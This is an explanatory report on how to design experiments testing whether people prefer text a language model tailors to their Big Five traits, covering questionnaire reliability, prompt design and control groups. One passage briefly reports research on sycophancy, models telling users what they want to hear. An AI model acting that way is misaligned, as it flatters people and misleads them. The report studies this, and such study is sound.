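# Testing whether people prefer text that a language model has tailored to their traits

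## What such an experiment asks, and its parts

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of writing to produce text in response to written instructions, called a prompt. The prompt can include facts about the reader, such as their age, occupation or scores on a personality questionnaire, which the model can use to tailor the text. Chatbots with hundreds of millions of users now personalise their replies, typically by placing information about the user in the prompt, as Kirk, Liu and colleagues point out in *PRISM-X* (2026). It is less clear whether people prefer the personalised replies to the ones they would otherwise have received. Researchers test this with controlled experiments in which people compare a text written with knowledge of their traits to one written without it.

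### Changing, noticing, preferring

Studies of personalised text test at least three things: whether adding a person's traits to the prompt changes the model's text, whether readers notice the change, and whether that person prefers the result. It is easy to mistake a positive result on one for a positive result on another.

A researcher can test whether personalisation changes the text without involving any readers. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, compared pairs of replies, one generic and one personalised, and picked the reply that showed more of some quality, such as emotional validation or deference to the user. The researchers then checked whether the model picked the personalised reply significantly more or less than half the time. If so, the user information changed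 the writing, but the result doesn't show whether any user wanted the change. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues excluded papers of this type from *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, their survey of persuasion experiments made public up to October 2025, because such papers measure properties of a text and record no response from a recipient.

Noticing is harder to separate from preferring, because people may call a reply personal just because they like it. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies for an earlier study. Each participant typed a request, saw replies from four unnamed models in random positions, and answered two separate questions: which reply they most preferred, and which felt most personalised. They picked the same reply for both in 79.4% of trials. A reply can also seem personal without using any information about the user.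 In *APM* (2026), a model that had no information about the user but was told to write as if it knew them well earned much higher personalisation scores from an automated judge.

People can also know that a message may be targeted at them and still respond to it much as they otherwise would. In a pilot for *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, 565 people saw political advertisements, some of which matched their personality. A pop-up warned one group that the matched advertisements might be targeted at them, but this did not significantly reduce how persuasive they found the advertisements.

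Preference needs its own test because tailoring can change a text without making people like it more. In *PRISM-X*, one of the four models had the participant's details in its prompt, either basic demographic facts or those facts plus a summary of preferences the person had expressed two years before. Participants picked this model's opening reply in 17.7% of trials and the generic model's in 22.0%, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Much of the difference seems to come from length, since the prompted model wrote shorter replies and the gap was no longer statistically significant after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for this.

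It also matters whose preference is measured. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had three hired annotators compare personalised replies with generic ones. The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised replies as no better than the generic version, though automated judges rated the personalised replies more favourably. But the replies drew on the attributes of other people, whose past conversations the researchers had taken from a public dataset, and Zhang and colleagues write that the user in question should ideally be the judge. The rest of this report is about that user's preference.

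### Terms

The traits in these experiments are usually the Big Five, the standard model in personality psychology, which places a person on five scales. The psychologist Jacob Hirsh defines them in everyday words in *Personality Targeted Advertisements*. Extraversion is how outgoing and talkative someone is, agreeableness is how compassionate rather than selfish they are, conscientiousness is how self-disciplined and industrious they are, and neuroticism is how anxious they are. Openness to experience covers creative interests and flexible thinking. A questionnaire gives each person a score on every scale, and "an extravert" means someone who scores high on extraversion.

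Tailored text is text that a model wrote after receiving information about its reader. Generic text is what the same model wrote for the same task without that information. Mismatched text is what the model writes when the profile in the prompt belongs to someone other than the reader. *A Multimedia Interactive Education System for Prostate Cancer Patients* reports that health researchers also distinguish *targeted* messages, which address a subgroup of the population, from *tailored* ones, which address the characteristics of an individual. For example, a leaflet for introverts is targeted, while a paragraph that a model writes from one woman's five trait scores is tailored.

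In the standard design, described in VIVA Pressbooks' *Experiments*, an experimental group receives the thing being tested and a control group does not. Random assignment uses chance, such as a coin toss, to decide who joins which group. This makes the groups comparable both on factors the researchers know about and on those they haven't thought of, as *Personally relevant online advertisements* notes for its own study of targeted advertising. The groups are comparable only on average, so two small groups can still differ by chance. Random assignment supports conclusions about the effect on the people in the experiment, but it doesn't make them representative of anyone else, so extending those conclusions to other people takes a separate argument.

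In a forced-choice question, the participant must pick one of the options shown and cannot declare a tie. The choice share is the percentage of choices that go to the tailored text. If participants had no preference and picked at random between two options, the choice share would be about 50%.

### An invented study of 40 people

The following study is invented. Nobody ran it, and its numbers are round so that the arithmetic stays easy.

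Forty adults fill in a Big Five questionnaire. A language model then writes short invitations to join a weekly walking group. It receives only the task when writing the generic invitation, but also receives one person's five scores when writing a tailored one. An invitation for someone high in extraversion might emphasize the company, and one for someone low in extraversion might emphasize the quiet of the route. Researchers randomly divide the adults into two groups of twenty. Each person sees two unlabeled invitations side by side and must pick one.

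The twenty people in the experimental group choose between an invitation tailored to their own scores and a generic one. The twenty in the control group choose between an invitation tailored to someone else's scores and the same generic one. In the experimental group, 14 of the 20 people choose the tailored text, a choice share of 70%, compared with 10 of 20, or 50%, in the control group.

This control group differs a little from the textbook kind because its members also receive a text that a model wrote from a personality profile, but the profile is not matched to the reader. If giving the model any profile led it to write warmer or more concrete invitations, those would appeal to most readers, and the choice share would rise in both groups. Comparing the groups is meant to isolate the fit effect, which is the part of a preference that exists because the text suits the particular reader.

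Each part of the design involves a decision that could change the result.

| Part of the study | Decision it raises |
|---|---|
| The questionnaire | Which traits to measure, how precisely, and in what form to give them to the model |
| The control group's invitation | Whose profile to use, and how different it should be from the reader's own |
| The obligation to pick one | Whether to allow ties, and how to word the question |
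| The side-by-side display | Which invitation goes on the left, and for whom |
| The 14 wins | How to rule out explanations other than fit, such as length or flattery |
| The forty participants | How large an effect a study of this size could detect |
| The readers as judges | Whether hired raters or another language model could stand in for them |
| A stated preference as the outcome | Whether to record ratings, payments or later behaviour as well |

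### Matched messages before language models

The idea of fitting a message to its reader is much older than language models. In the 1990s health educators began to use computers to collect patients' answers and print leaflets based on them. Kreuter, Strecher and Glassman (1999), in *One size does not fit all*, argued that mass-produced brochures could not address the needs and concerns of different individuals. Skinner, Campbell and colleagues (1999), in *How effective is tailored print communication?*, found that people in early trials remembered and read tailored leaflets more than similar untailored ones, and that in six of eight direct comparisons, people who received the tailored version changed their health behaviour more.

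*Does tailoring matter?* (Noar, Benac and Harris, 2007), a larger review, pooled 57 studies with 58,454 participants and found a small effect. The average correlation between receiving tailored material and changing one's behaviour was .074, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That is roughly the correlation there would be if 54% of people with tailored leaflets changed their behaviour and 46% of the others did. The effect also varied with what the tailored material was compared with.

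Several health trials developed comparisons that experiments on language models now need. *Effectiveness of a tailored communication intervention to improve physical activity* reports a trial with patients who had high blood pressure. Its tailored and generic brochures had the same structure, page count and graphic format, so that only the degree of customisation differed. In *Understanding How People Process Health Information*, Kreuter, Bull and colleagues randomly assigned 198 overweight adults to tailored weight-loss material, a standard American Heart Association brochure, or the standard content laid out to look tailored. The third version separates the appearance of tailoring from the substance. A trial by Blissmer and McAuley with 196 employees, summarised in *Quality assessment of message tailoring studies*, included a deliberately mismatched condition in which participants received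 exercise advice written for a stage of readiness to change that was not their own. The control group in the invented study is based on this design.

*Personalized Persuasion* (Hirsh, Kang and Bodenhausen, 2012) tested five advertisements for one mobile phone, each aimed at one of the Big Five personality traits. The extraversion version promised contact with friends and a place wherever the excitement was, while the conscientiousness version promised productivity and achieved goals. The 324 survey respondents rated an advertisement more favourably the more closely it fitted their own personality. They rated the advertisements but did not have to choose between them. Because every advertisement was aimed at some trait, the study compared better matches with worse ones and does not show how a matched advertisement would have fared against a good generic one.

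Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, tested the idea on Facebook, where they could observe purchases. They used an existing database to find pages whose fans tended to score high or low on a trait ("Stargate" for introversion, "Making People Laugh" for extraversion). They then aimed advertisements at people who had liked those pages, so nobody had to fill in a questionnaire for the campaigns.

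In the first of their three studies, women saw beauty advertisements written for extraverts or for introverts. Advertisements that matched the viewer's personality reached about 1.58 million people and led to 238 purchases, while mismatched ones reached about 1.55 million and led to 152. That is about 15 purchases per 100,000 people reached, compared with about 10, so people who saw a matched advertisement were about one and a half times as likely to buy. Clicks did not differ. In the second study, which advertised a crossword app to people high or low in openness, those who saw the matching version were 1.31 times as likely to install it, mainly because of the low-openness audience.

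The third study comes closest to testing tailored text against generic text. The audience for a puzzle game was introverted on average, and the researchers compared the company's usual copy ("Ready? FIRE!") with a gentler line about winding down after a hard day. Of the people the gentler line reached, 0.37% installed the game, compared with 0.32% for the usual copy. The main test had no extraverted audience for comparison, so some of the difference could have arisen because the gentler line appealed more to everyone. Matz and colleagues cite supplementary evidence that general appeal does not explain all of it.

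In reply, *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* (Eckles, Gordon and Johnson, 2018) raised the more serious objection that the advertisements were not delivered at random. An advertising platform's software predicts who is likely to respond to a given advertisement and is more likely to show it to those people, so two advertisements aimed at the same audience can reach different kinds of people within it. A difference in purchases may then be due mostly to differences between the viewers rather than to the wording.

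The reach figures in the crossword study are consistent with this worry. Within the low-openness audience, where most of the effect on installs arose, the matching advertisement reached 18,210 people and the mismatched one reached 8,926. Assigning people by coin toss would have produced groups of about equal size. Budgets or bidding could also explain the gap, and unequal numbers alone do not prove that the two groups of viewers differed, but the design did not ensure that they were alike.

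Braun and Schwartz (2024) argue that platforms have little incentive to let experimenters separate the effect of an advertisement's content from the algorithm's selection of users. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) therefore advises against relying on platform comparisons for causal evidence about content meant for use elsewhere. An experimenter who recruits forty people and assigns them by coin toss avoids this problem, but the sample is tiny and the participants' choice has no money at stake.

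## Measuring the traits and producing the tailored text

Before people in the walking-group study can choose between invitations, the researchers need trait scores for each person and invitations that fit those scores. An error in the scores, the prompt or the writing can make the text fit its reader less well. If the tailoring is poor, a study can find no preference for tailored text even if people would have preferred a well-tailored version.

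### How reliable the questionnaires are

A Big Five questionnaire asks people how well short descriptions fit them. The Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI) has two items per trait and takes about a minute. For extraversion, people rate from 1 to 7 how well "extraverted, enthusiastic" and "reserved, quiet" describe them, and the second rating is scored in reverse. Longer questionnaires include the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI) and a list of 100 adjectives.

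A reliable questionnaire gives the same person roughly the same score twice, so researchers check reliability by testing people on two occasions and correlating the scores. Gosling (2003), which introduced the TIPI, did this with 180 students who took the TIPI twice, six weeks apart, and 114 who took the BFI twice, about two weeks apart. The last column of the table shows internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha), which measures how strongly the answers to a trait's items correlate on a single occasion.

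| Trait | BFI, 44 items: retest | TIPI, 10 items: retest | TIPI: internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .82 | .77 | .68 |
| Agreeableness | .76 | .71 | .40 |
| Conscientiousness | .76 | .76 | .50 |
| Emotional stability (the reverse of neuroticism) | .83 | .70 | .73 |
| Openness | .80 | .62 | .45 |
| Mean | .80 | .72 | |

The longer questionnaire has higher retest reliability, especially for openness, though the comparison is a little unfair to the TIPI because the students who took it waited three times as long between tests. The TIPI's internal consistency figures look much worse, partly because alpha rises with the number and similarity of items, and the TIPI has only two items per trait, chosen to cover different sides of it. Gosling therefore advises researchers who correct for unreliability to use the retest figures.

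Later studies found a similar spread across traits. In *The Moderating Role of Personality*, a study of meditation, the TIPI's two-item reliability was .83 for extraversion and .41 for agreeableness. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, the Italian version had alphas of .70 and .32 for the same two traits. Ten items may be enough for the walking-group invitations if extraversion is the most important trait for that test, but a longer form is easier to justify in a study about openness.

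The BFI-10 is another ten-item, one-minute questionnaire. Rammstedt, Kemper and colleagues (2013), in *A Short Scale for Assessing the Big Five Dimensions of Personality*, tested it on a large representative sample and judged its measurement properties "sufficient". A 20-item form with four items per trait is a compromise between the shortest and longest questionnaires. By the Spearman-Brown formula, doubling the number of items in a scale raises an alpha of .45 to about .62, provided the new items are as good as the old ones.

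### What is lost when scores become categories

Many experiments turn scores into categories, such as introvert and extravert. Type sorters such as the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator also report categories. This discards information about degree. Someone just above the cutoff gets the same label as the most outgoing person in the sample, and the opposite label from someone just below the cutoff. If scores follow a bell curve, splitting them at the middle reduces their correlation with anything else to about 80% of what it was. Discarding about a third of the participants would reduce a study's precision by roughly as much.

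Labels can also change when people retake the test. If people took the TIPI twice, six weeks apart, and researchers split each trait's scores into high and low at the median both times, only about a quarter of people would get the same five labels. This estimate uses the retest correlations in the table and assumes the traits are independent.

These errors shrink the result of an experiment by an amount that is easy to calculate. Suppose everyone is truly either an introvert or an extravert. When an invitation truly fits its reader, a share *m* of readers choose it over the generic one. When it fits the opposite type, a share *u* do. Now suppose the questionnaire puts a share *e* of people on the wrong side. Those people get the wrong type's invitation in the matched group and, by accident, the right one in the mismatched group. The choice shares become:

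- matched group: (1 − *e*)*m* + *eu*
- mismatched group: (1 − *e*)*u* + *em*

Subtracting the second from the first gives (1 − 2*e*)(*m* − *u*), so the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. If *m* is 60%, *u* is 50% and *e* is 0.2, the matched group's share falls to 58% and the mismatched group's rises to 52%, which reduces the gap from 10 points to 6. The sample needed to detect a gap is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so the study needs 1/0.6², or about 2.8 times as many people. At *e* = 0.3 the gap is 4 points and the study needs more than six times as many. At *e* = 0.5 the labels are no better than chance and the gap disappears.

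An error rate of 0.2 is realistic for a short questionnaire. The TIPI's average retest correlation of .72 implies that about 18% of people are placed on the wrong side of the cut. The BFI's .80 implies about 15%, and the TIPI's .62 for openness implies about 21%. These estimates assume that scores follow a bell curve, that the cut is at the middle, and that the retest correlation is a fair measure of reliability. On these figures, a study using the BFI would need about a sixth fewer participants than one using the TIPI, which may well justify the few extra minutes it takes to complete.

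The formula assumes two distinct types of people, which makes it overstate how much measurement errors shrink the gap. Real scores are continuous, and most people on the wrong side of a cutoff are close to it. If preference for the lively invitation rises steadily with extraversion, the TIPI's errors shrink a 10-point gap only to about 8.5 points. Either way, researchers lose less by giving the model each person's actual scores than by giving it labels.

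### Before the choice or after it

Individual tailoring requires participants to complete the questionnaire first, because the model needs their scores to write for them. But someone who has just called herself reserved and quiet may then pick the quiet invitation to be consistent, or may guess what the study is about. Adding a control group that receives mismatched invitations doesn't remove this problem. The same wish to be consistent would make its members less likely to choose an invitation written for someone else, which widens the gap between the groups.

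Giving the questionnaire afterwards avoids this bias, but then the researchers can only prepare texts for broad types and find out later whom each text suited. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, put their 20-item questionnaire last to limit such bias and accepted less control over the make-up of their groups. The make-up of small groups can vary widely. If twenty people see the invitation for extraverts and half the population is extraverted, the group will include between 6 and 14 extraverts in about 95% of studies. The choice of text may also affect the answers, since someone who has just picked a lively invitation may feel livelier when answering the questionnaire.

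A third option is to give the questionnaire in a separate session some weeks earlier, among other questions that disguise its purpose. The TIPI's six-week retest figures suggest the scores would still be usable. Some people won't return for the second session, so the researchers should assign groups only among those who do.

### Traits inferred from conversations

Commercial chatbots are more likely to infer users' traits from past conversations than to give them a personality test. An experimenter could also infer traits this way, which would avoid priming people with a questionnaire, but the inferences are often wrong.

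Before the comparison of replies described earlier, Zhang and colleagues tested this step by having Meta's Llama-3.3-70B list stable attributes of users from their conversations. Three annotators judged 1,983 attributes of 77 users, 47 of them real people and 30 from artificial datasets. The annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the attributes when the conversations were real, so tests on artificial conversations make the task look easier than it is.

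GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, classified the reasons annotators were uncertain about 1,225 inferred attributes. In 53.9% of cases, the model that inferred the attribute had overgeneralised, for example by concluding from one translation request that the user "is learning French". In another 20.3%, the visible conversation contained no evidence for the attribute. In 16.1%, the model had treated the content of a task as a fact about the user, such as five years of marketing experience mentioned in a fictional cover letter. These attributes are facts and habits rather than Big Five scores, but a model could just as easily make similar mistakes about personality, for example by reading one worried message before an exam as a sign of high neuroticism.

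Zhang and colleagues repaired many of the errors by training a small classifier on the annotators' judgements to flag doubtful attributes, which the original model then revised or removed. In a trial with 250 attributes, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to above 90%. But the annotators agreed with one another only modestly, and they were judging strangers. An experimenter can ask participants to correct their own profiles, but this reminds them of their traits just before the choice, much as a questionnaire does.

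### Whether traits predict preferences

Accurate trait scores help with tailoring only if people with different traits want different text. *Can LLMs Discern the Traits Influencing Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACIFIC, a dataset for testing whether personality helps a model predict what a user wants. It contains 1,200 statements of preference in 20 areas of life, such as travel and personal finance. Each comes with a question and four possible answers, only one of which suits the user. In one example, a user who only enjoys concerts from a crowded standing area asks about festival tickets. The right answer is a pass for the front-stage pit, and the wrong ones include a reserved seat in the grandstand.

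Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, answered 200 of these questions when given different information about the user. The prompts never included the statement that gave away the answer.

| Information in the prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 25.75% |
| Five preferences reflecting mixed traits | 29.25% |
| Five preferences reflecting the same trait as the question | 63% |
| The same five, plus two reflecting other traits | 61.75% |
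| Five preferences reflecting the question's trait, each with its trait label | 76% |

A model's accuracy at picking the answer the dataset counts as correct rose from 29.25% to 63%, where guessing would give 25%. No readers with known personality scores made any choices, so this increase is weaker evidence than it looks that preferences in one area of life reveal preferences in another through personality.

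The dataset also builds in the link between trait and preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, wrote the preferences, questions and answers to fit particular traits and then scored them for those traits. The quality filter kept an item only if the right answer expressed the same trait as the preference and the wrong answers did not clearly do so. Gemma's success therefore shows that one model can recover the preferences another assigns to extraverts. Human annotators agreed with 95% of the trait labels in a sample of 200, which shows that people make similar associations, but real extraverts might still choose differently. The phone-advertisement study by Hirsh, Kang and Bodenhausen is more direct evidence, though it is much older.

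Zhao and colleagues also tested their methods on questions from an older dataset, PrefEval. When given preferences that reflected the question's trait, the model answered 82.5% of the questions correctly, and adding trait labels did not improve the result. A personality score may add little once the model has some of a person's actual preferences.

### Prompts that differ only in the profile

The prompts for tailored, mismatched and generic text should be identical except for the profile. For the walking group, every prompt could specify an invitation of about 80 words, give the time and place, and include an instruction to use any information about the reader. If only the tailored prompt included an instruction to be warm and personal, readers might prefer the result for its tone. In the *APM* experiment, a similar instruction was enough to make an automated judge classify replies as personal.

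Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, followed this principle in a study of short messages encouraging exercise. They produced messages in four ways, ranging from a plain prompt to a model with extra training on people's feedback, and ran each method with and without the reader's Big Five scores. The plain prompt told the model to use any personality information provided, so the same instruction worked with or without the scores. Ninety participants recalled five moments from their past week and rated messages they might have received at each.

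Ratings of individual messages did not detectably differ depending on whether the model had the scores, and the elaborate methods did no better than the plain prompt. Participants who received a larger share of personality-informed messages did rate the messages as more personalised and appropriate overall, but that share ranged only from 40% to 57% and was not randomly assigned. It depended on the models, which could classify a moment as unsuitable and send nothing, as they did in 1,255 of 3,600 cases. In a choice experiment, every prompt should produce a text, because refusals would affect which texts people compare.

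The prompt should also tell the model not to name the trait, as the prompts of Meguellati and colleagues did. An invitation that opens with "as an introvert" reveals which text is tailored and may annoy the reader.

A score of 5 out of 7 for agreeableness looks high, but may be below average where most people call themselves sympathetic and warm. Giving the model each score's rank in a comparison group avoids this misreading. But more detail doesn't always help. When Zhao and colleagues added trait labels for the possible answers as well as for the user's preferences, accuracy fell from 76% to 57.25%. With labels alone, it was 37.75%.

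Models also tend to use more of a profile than people think they should. Zhang and colleagues paired 41 requests with attributes of real users, making 3,969 pairs, and had three people and five models label whether each attribute should affect the reply. Each person marked about 20% of the attributes as relevant, while the models marked between 40% and 60%. The models' labels agreed with one another more than the people's did, but that doesn't show the labels were correct. One small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question, on the grounds that the explanation could draw on creative processes.

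This matters for the walking group because the model receives five scores and may use them all. An invitation that promises company for the extravert, a printed timetable for the conscientious and reassurance for the anxious may read worse than one that makes a single appeal well. The instructions can allow the model to ignore irrelevant traits, but Zhang and colleagues found that better prompts helped only marginally and that extra training on the annotators' judgements worked better. A simpler remedy is to choose the one or two relevant traits in advance and leave out the others.

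### Checking the texts before anyone chooses

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt produces texts that vary in quality. If a study uses only one text per profile, the effect of a lucky phrase can be mistaken for a benefit of tailoring. If the walking group's single generic invitation happened to be dull, the 70% choice share would partly reflect that. Drawing several texts from every prompt, including the generic one, and assigning them at random reduces this risk. The number of texts needed depends on the statistics of small samples.

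The researchers should then check that the texts express what they intended, a step called a manipulation check. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), naming a Big Five trait in the prompt generally raised that trait's score in the model's dialogue, compared with a prompt that specified no personality. The rise was clear for openness and neuroticism but smaller for conscientiousness and agreeableness. This may be because chatbots already write in an orderly and friendly way, which leaves less room for an increase. A study of agreeableness could therefore end up comparing two nearly identical texts.

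The prompt in that study gave the model a personality instead of asking it to write for a reader with that personality. These approaches differ most for neuroticism. Zhao and colleagues assume that people generally like things that mirror their other traits, but that anxious people want safety. In their example, a calm traveller prefers a 45-minute layover because it is efficient, while an anxious one prefers three hours. A good text for an anxious reader should therefore sound reassuring, and a check for anxious writing would reject it.

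For the walking group, people who are not in the study could read the invitations without the profiles and say whether each seems meant for someone high or low in extraversion. If they are right only slightly more than half the time, the tailoring is too faint to test. The researchers also mix in the generic invitations, which raters should place near the middle. They set the pass mark beforehand and replace any text that fails with a new one generated from the same prompt. If they screen the tailored texts for general quality, they should screen the generic ones too, because otherwise people would prefer the tailored texts partly for their better editing.

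Many texts that a model writes to express a trait may not express it clearly. Gemini wrote all 1,200 PACIFIC preferences for this purpose, but only 803 passed the filter, which required a confidence of at least 70% from the scoring model.

Using a language model as the checker is cheaper but can introduce its own bias. Zhao and colleagues found that a model asked to identify the trait behind a stated preference was right at least 95% of the time for the high end of each trait, but at most 5% of the time for the low end of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness. They attribute this to training that rewards models for favouring socially desirable qualities. The same model scored at least 85% for the low end of every trait when it judged the possible answers instead, so the failure depends on what the model has to judge. Before relying on a model to check invitations written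 for introverts, researchers should test it on some that people have already recognised as written for introverts.

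## Control groups and comparison texts

Collecting people's traits is worthwhile only if people prefer tailored text partly because it fits those traits. Researchers separate fit from general quality by choosing what to compare the tailored text with.

### Quality and fit

A text's appeal to a reader can be treated as the sum of its general quality, which is the same for everyone, and its fit, which varies from reader to reader. Three numbers, each in percentage points of choice share, then describe the walking-group study:

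- *q* is how much better an invitation is, for readers in general, when the model writes from a profile than when it writes without one.
- *g* is the gain in fit over a generic invitation when the profile is the reader's own.
- *h* is the loss in fit, again compared with a generic invitation, when the profile is someone else's.

| Options the participant sees | Expected share for the first option (%) | What the share reflects |
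|---|---|---|
| Text from own profile, generic text | 50 + *q* + *g* | Quality and fit together |
| Text from another's profile, generic text | 50 + *q* − *h* | Quality, less the harm from mismatch |
| Two generic texts | 50 | Choices when nothing is tailored |

In the experimental group, 14 of 20 people chose the tailored invitation, so *q* + *g* is 20 points. That group's choices don't show how those points divide between *q* and *g*. If all 20 points come from quality, perhaps because even extraverts prefer an invitation that mentions a quiet riverside path to a vague one, the organisers could send everyone that invitation without asking about personality.

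The result also depends on how good the generic text is. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews earlier persuasion research in which messages tailored to personality or values can beat generic ones, but it also cites large studies in which such targeting added little to a strong generic prompt. A weak generic prompt would make tailoring look more effective than it is, so the researchers should ask the model for the best possible invitation to a general audience. Text from a model tuned on many people's pooled preferences would be an even more demanding comparison.

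Many persuasion experiments have a control group that reads nothing. Noels and colleagues describe one in which about 24% of people who read no article agreed with a statement, compared with 47% of those who read a human-written propaganda article. That comparison measures the effect of receiving a message at all. People who read nothing have no texts to choose between, so the walking-group study could use such a group only if it also measured an outcome such as sign-ups.

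Researchers can test their procedure by showing people two generic invitations generated from the same prompt, with one arbitrarily recorded as "tailored". People should choose that one about 50% of the time. A large difference from 50% across many people and texts would suggest a fault, such as software that always displays the "tailored" text first. *Less Is Personal* (2026) includes a similar check of whether its method of selecting control profiles could create an apparent benefit on its own. Researchers can also use generic pairs to measure how much drafts from the same prompt vary in appeal.

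### The yoked control

The control group in the invented study lets the researchers subtract out *q*. They yoke each control participant to one member of the experimental group, giving the control participant the invitation the model wrote for that member.

The Belgian psychologist Jozef Nuttin used yoking to test whether people like the letters of their own names. Two people separately saw the same pairs of letters and circled the one they preferred in each. Some letters came from the first person's name and some from the second's. If everybody likes A more than U, both people will tend to circle A, regardless of whose name contains it. Apart from chance, a difference between their choices must therefore come from whose name contains the letter. Nuttin found that people did prefer their own letters, without realising it.

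For the walking group, the researchers form twenty pairs and randomly assign one member of each pair to the experimental group and the other to the control group. The model uses the experimental member's scores to write a tailored invitation. Each member then chooses separately between that invitation and the same generic one.

The same twenty tailored invitations therefore appear in both groups, and any general advantage they have raises both choice shares. Subtracting the control group's share from the experimental group's gives (50 + *q* + *g*) − (50 + *q* − *h*), which is *g* + *h*. If 14 of the 20 controls had also chosen the tailored text, the estimate of fit would be zero, even though 70% of the experimental group chose it. If 12 had, the estimate would be 10 points. In the invented study 10 did, so the estimate is 20 points, leaving aside whether chance could produce such a gap.

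But *g* + *h* is still a mixture. These three accounts all predict the same result:

| Account | *q* | *g* | *h* | Experimental group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right profile helps | 0 | 20 | 0 | 70% | 50% |
| A bit of everything | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70% | 50% |
| Only the wrong profile matters | 20 | 0 | 20 | 70% | 50% |

Under the last explanation, writing from a profile improves the invitation for everyone, but a wrong profile cancels the improvement. Knowing the reader's traits therefore helps only by preventing the use of a wrong profile.

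A third group could help separate the accounts. Its members would choose between the generic invitation and one that the model wrote from an average profile, with every score at the population mean. The second invitation would have any advantage that comes from writing to a profile, but it should neither suit nor clash with most readers, so its share would be roughly 50 + *q*. The separation would be imperfect because an average profile fits people with near-average scores fairly well.

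*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses similar conditions in an automated study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. It runs the same 3,298 test items with no user profile, a matching profile and a mismatched one. Some conditions include a long technical conversation instead of a profile, to measure the effect of prompt length alone. For the walking group, the equivalent would be a generic prompt padded with irrelevant facts.

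Even the wrong profile can also shift an evaluator towards personalised text. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator who knew nothing about the user preferred the reply written without a profile in 62.5% of comparisons. When the evaluator saw the user's true profile, the figure fell to 54.8%, a shift of 7.7 points towards the personalised reply. A scrambled profile removed 57% of that shift, so the remaining 43%, or about 3 points, did not depend on having the right profile. The evaluator was not the user, so these figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect in readers, but a study without a mismatched condition could not separate the two parts of the shift.

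Subtracting one group's share from the other's works best when the shares of readers who choose the tailored text are near 50%. Suppose fit multiplies the odds of choosing the tailored text by the same factor for every reader. A factor that raises a share from 50% to 70% would raise one from 90% only to about 95%. So if the generic invitation is so poor that nearly everyone rejects it, the gap between the groups shrinks even though fit matters just as much. A strong generic text also helps here, because it keeps the shares closer to 50%.

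In a variant without generic text, both members of a pair see the same two invitations, one written from each member's profile, and the researchers count how often people choose their own. If one invitation is simply better, both members will tend to choose it, so one picks their own and the other doesn't. Differences in quality therefore cancel out within each pair, and if the invitations don't fit their intended readers any better, the expected share of people choosing their own is 50%. All forty people provide evidence about fit, but this design can't test whether people prefer a tailored invitation to a good generic one.

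### Whose profile to use

A randomly chosen stranger may resemble the reader. In *Tailored Cigarette Warning Messages*, for example, researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of warning, each suited to a different combination of loss aversion (how strongly someone minds losses) and delay discounting (how much less someone values rewards that come later). By chance, 23.3% of participants received the kind best suited to them. These participants rated their warnings about a quarter of a standard deviation more effective than the other participants rated theirs.

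If there are *k* equally common types of reader, text tailored to a random stranger will fit about one reader in *k*, which reduces the gap between the groups to 1 − 1/*k* of its full size. With four types, the gap shrinks by a quarter. With only introverts and extraverts, it shrinks by half, and the study would need about four times as many participants to detect it.

Pairing each introvert with an extravert restores the full gap. For a continuous trait that follows a bell curve, reversing the reader's score produces a profile that is, on average, about 1.4 times as far from the reader's as a random person's would be. But reversing a score near the average gives another score near the average, so people in the middle never receive a real mismatch. The researchers could recruit only people with high or low scores, but the result would then apply only to those people.

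Researchers could also reverse a participant's scores and have the model write from this artificial profile. That guarantees a large difference between the two profiles, but the control group would then read new texts that might be better or worse than the originals. Yoking each participant to a real person with opposite scores keeps the same texts in both groups.

Researchers can make the wrong profile used for a control text as similar as possible to the right one. *Less Is Personal* uses an automated test of profiles built from users' records. Its controls range from the loosest, which swap in another user's whole profile, to the tightest, which replaces a record with one from another user that has similar content and is equally relevant to the task. If the text gets worse even with the tightest control, the cause is more likely to be the change of user than the record's content.

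*Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 702 earlier persuasion experiments, with 206,482 participants, that tested messages matched to people's motivations, such as their goals and values. Matching had an average correlation of .20 with attitudes, intentions and behaviour, but the correlation varied with the comparison message.

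| Matched message compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| A message that conflicts with the person's motivations | .30 |
| A mismatched message of unclear type | .28 |
| A message unrelated to those motivations | .19 |
| A generic message | .17 |
| A message that mixes appeals to different people | .17 |

The effect was significantly larger against conflicting messages than against generic ones. Generic messages may do relatively well because writers design them for the average person, so they already fit many readers. For instance, American advertisements often appeal to individualism, which suits most of their audience. On these figures, a study using a conflicting message would need only about a third as many people as one using a generic message. But some of the difference may have other causes, because the figures come from separate studies, which also varied in topic and method.

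Text written for the opposite of a reader's profile is the more efficient comparison for testing whether fit matters at all. Text written for a random profile better represents what happens when a company mixes up two customers' data. Deciding whether to tailor still requires a comparison with generic text.

### When the wrong profile does the damage

Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, separated the benefit of a match from the harm of a mismatch in a single experiment. They randomly assigned 1,101 Americans to see a liberal, conservative or politically neutral advertisement for a fictional organisation that aimed to reduce crime. For moderate liberals, their statistical model predicted that, compared with the neutral advertisement, the conservative one would lower attitudes by 1.05 standard deviations and the liberal one would raise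 them by 0.07.

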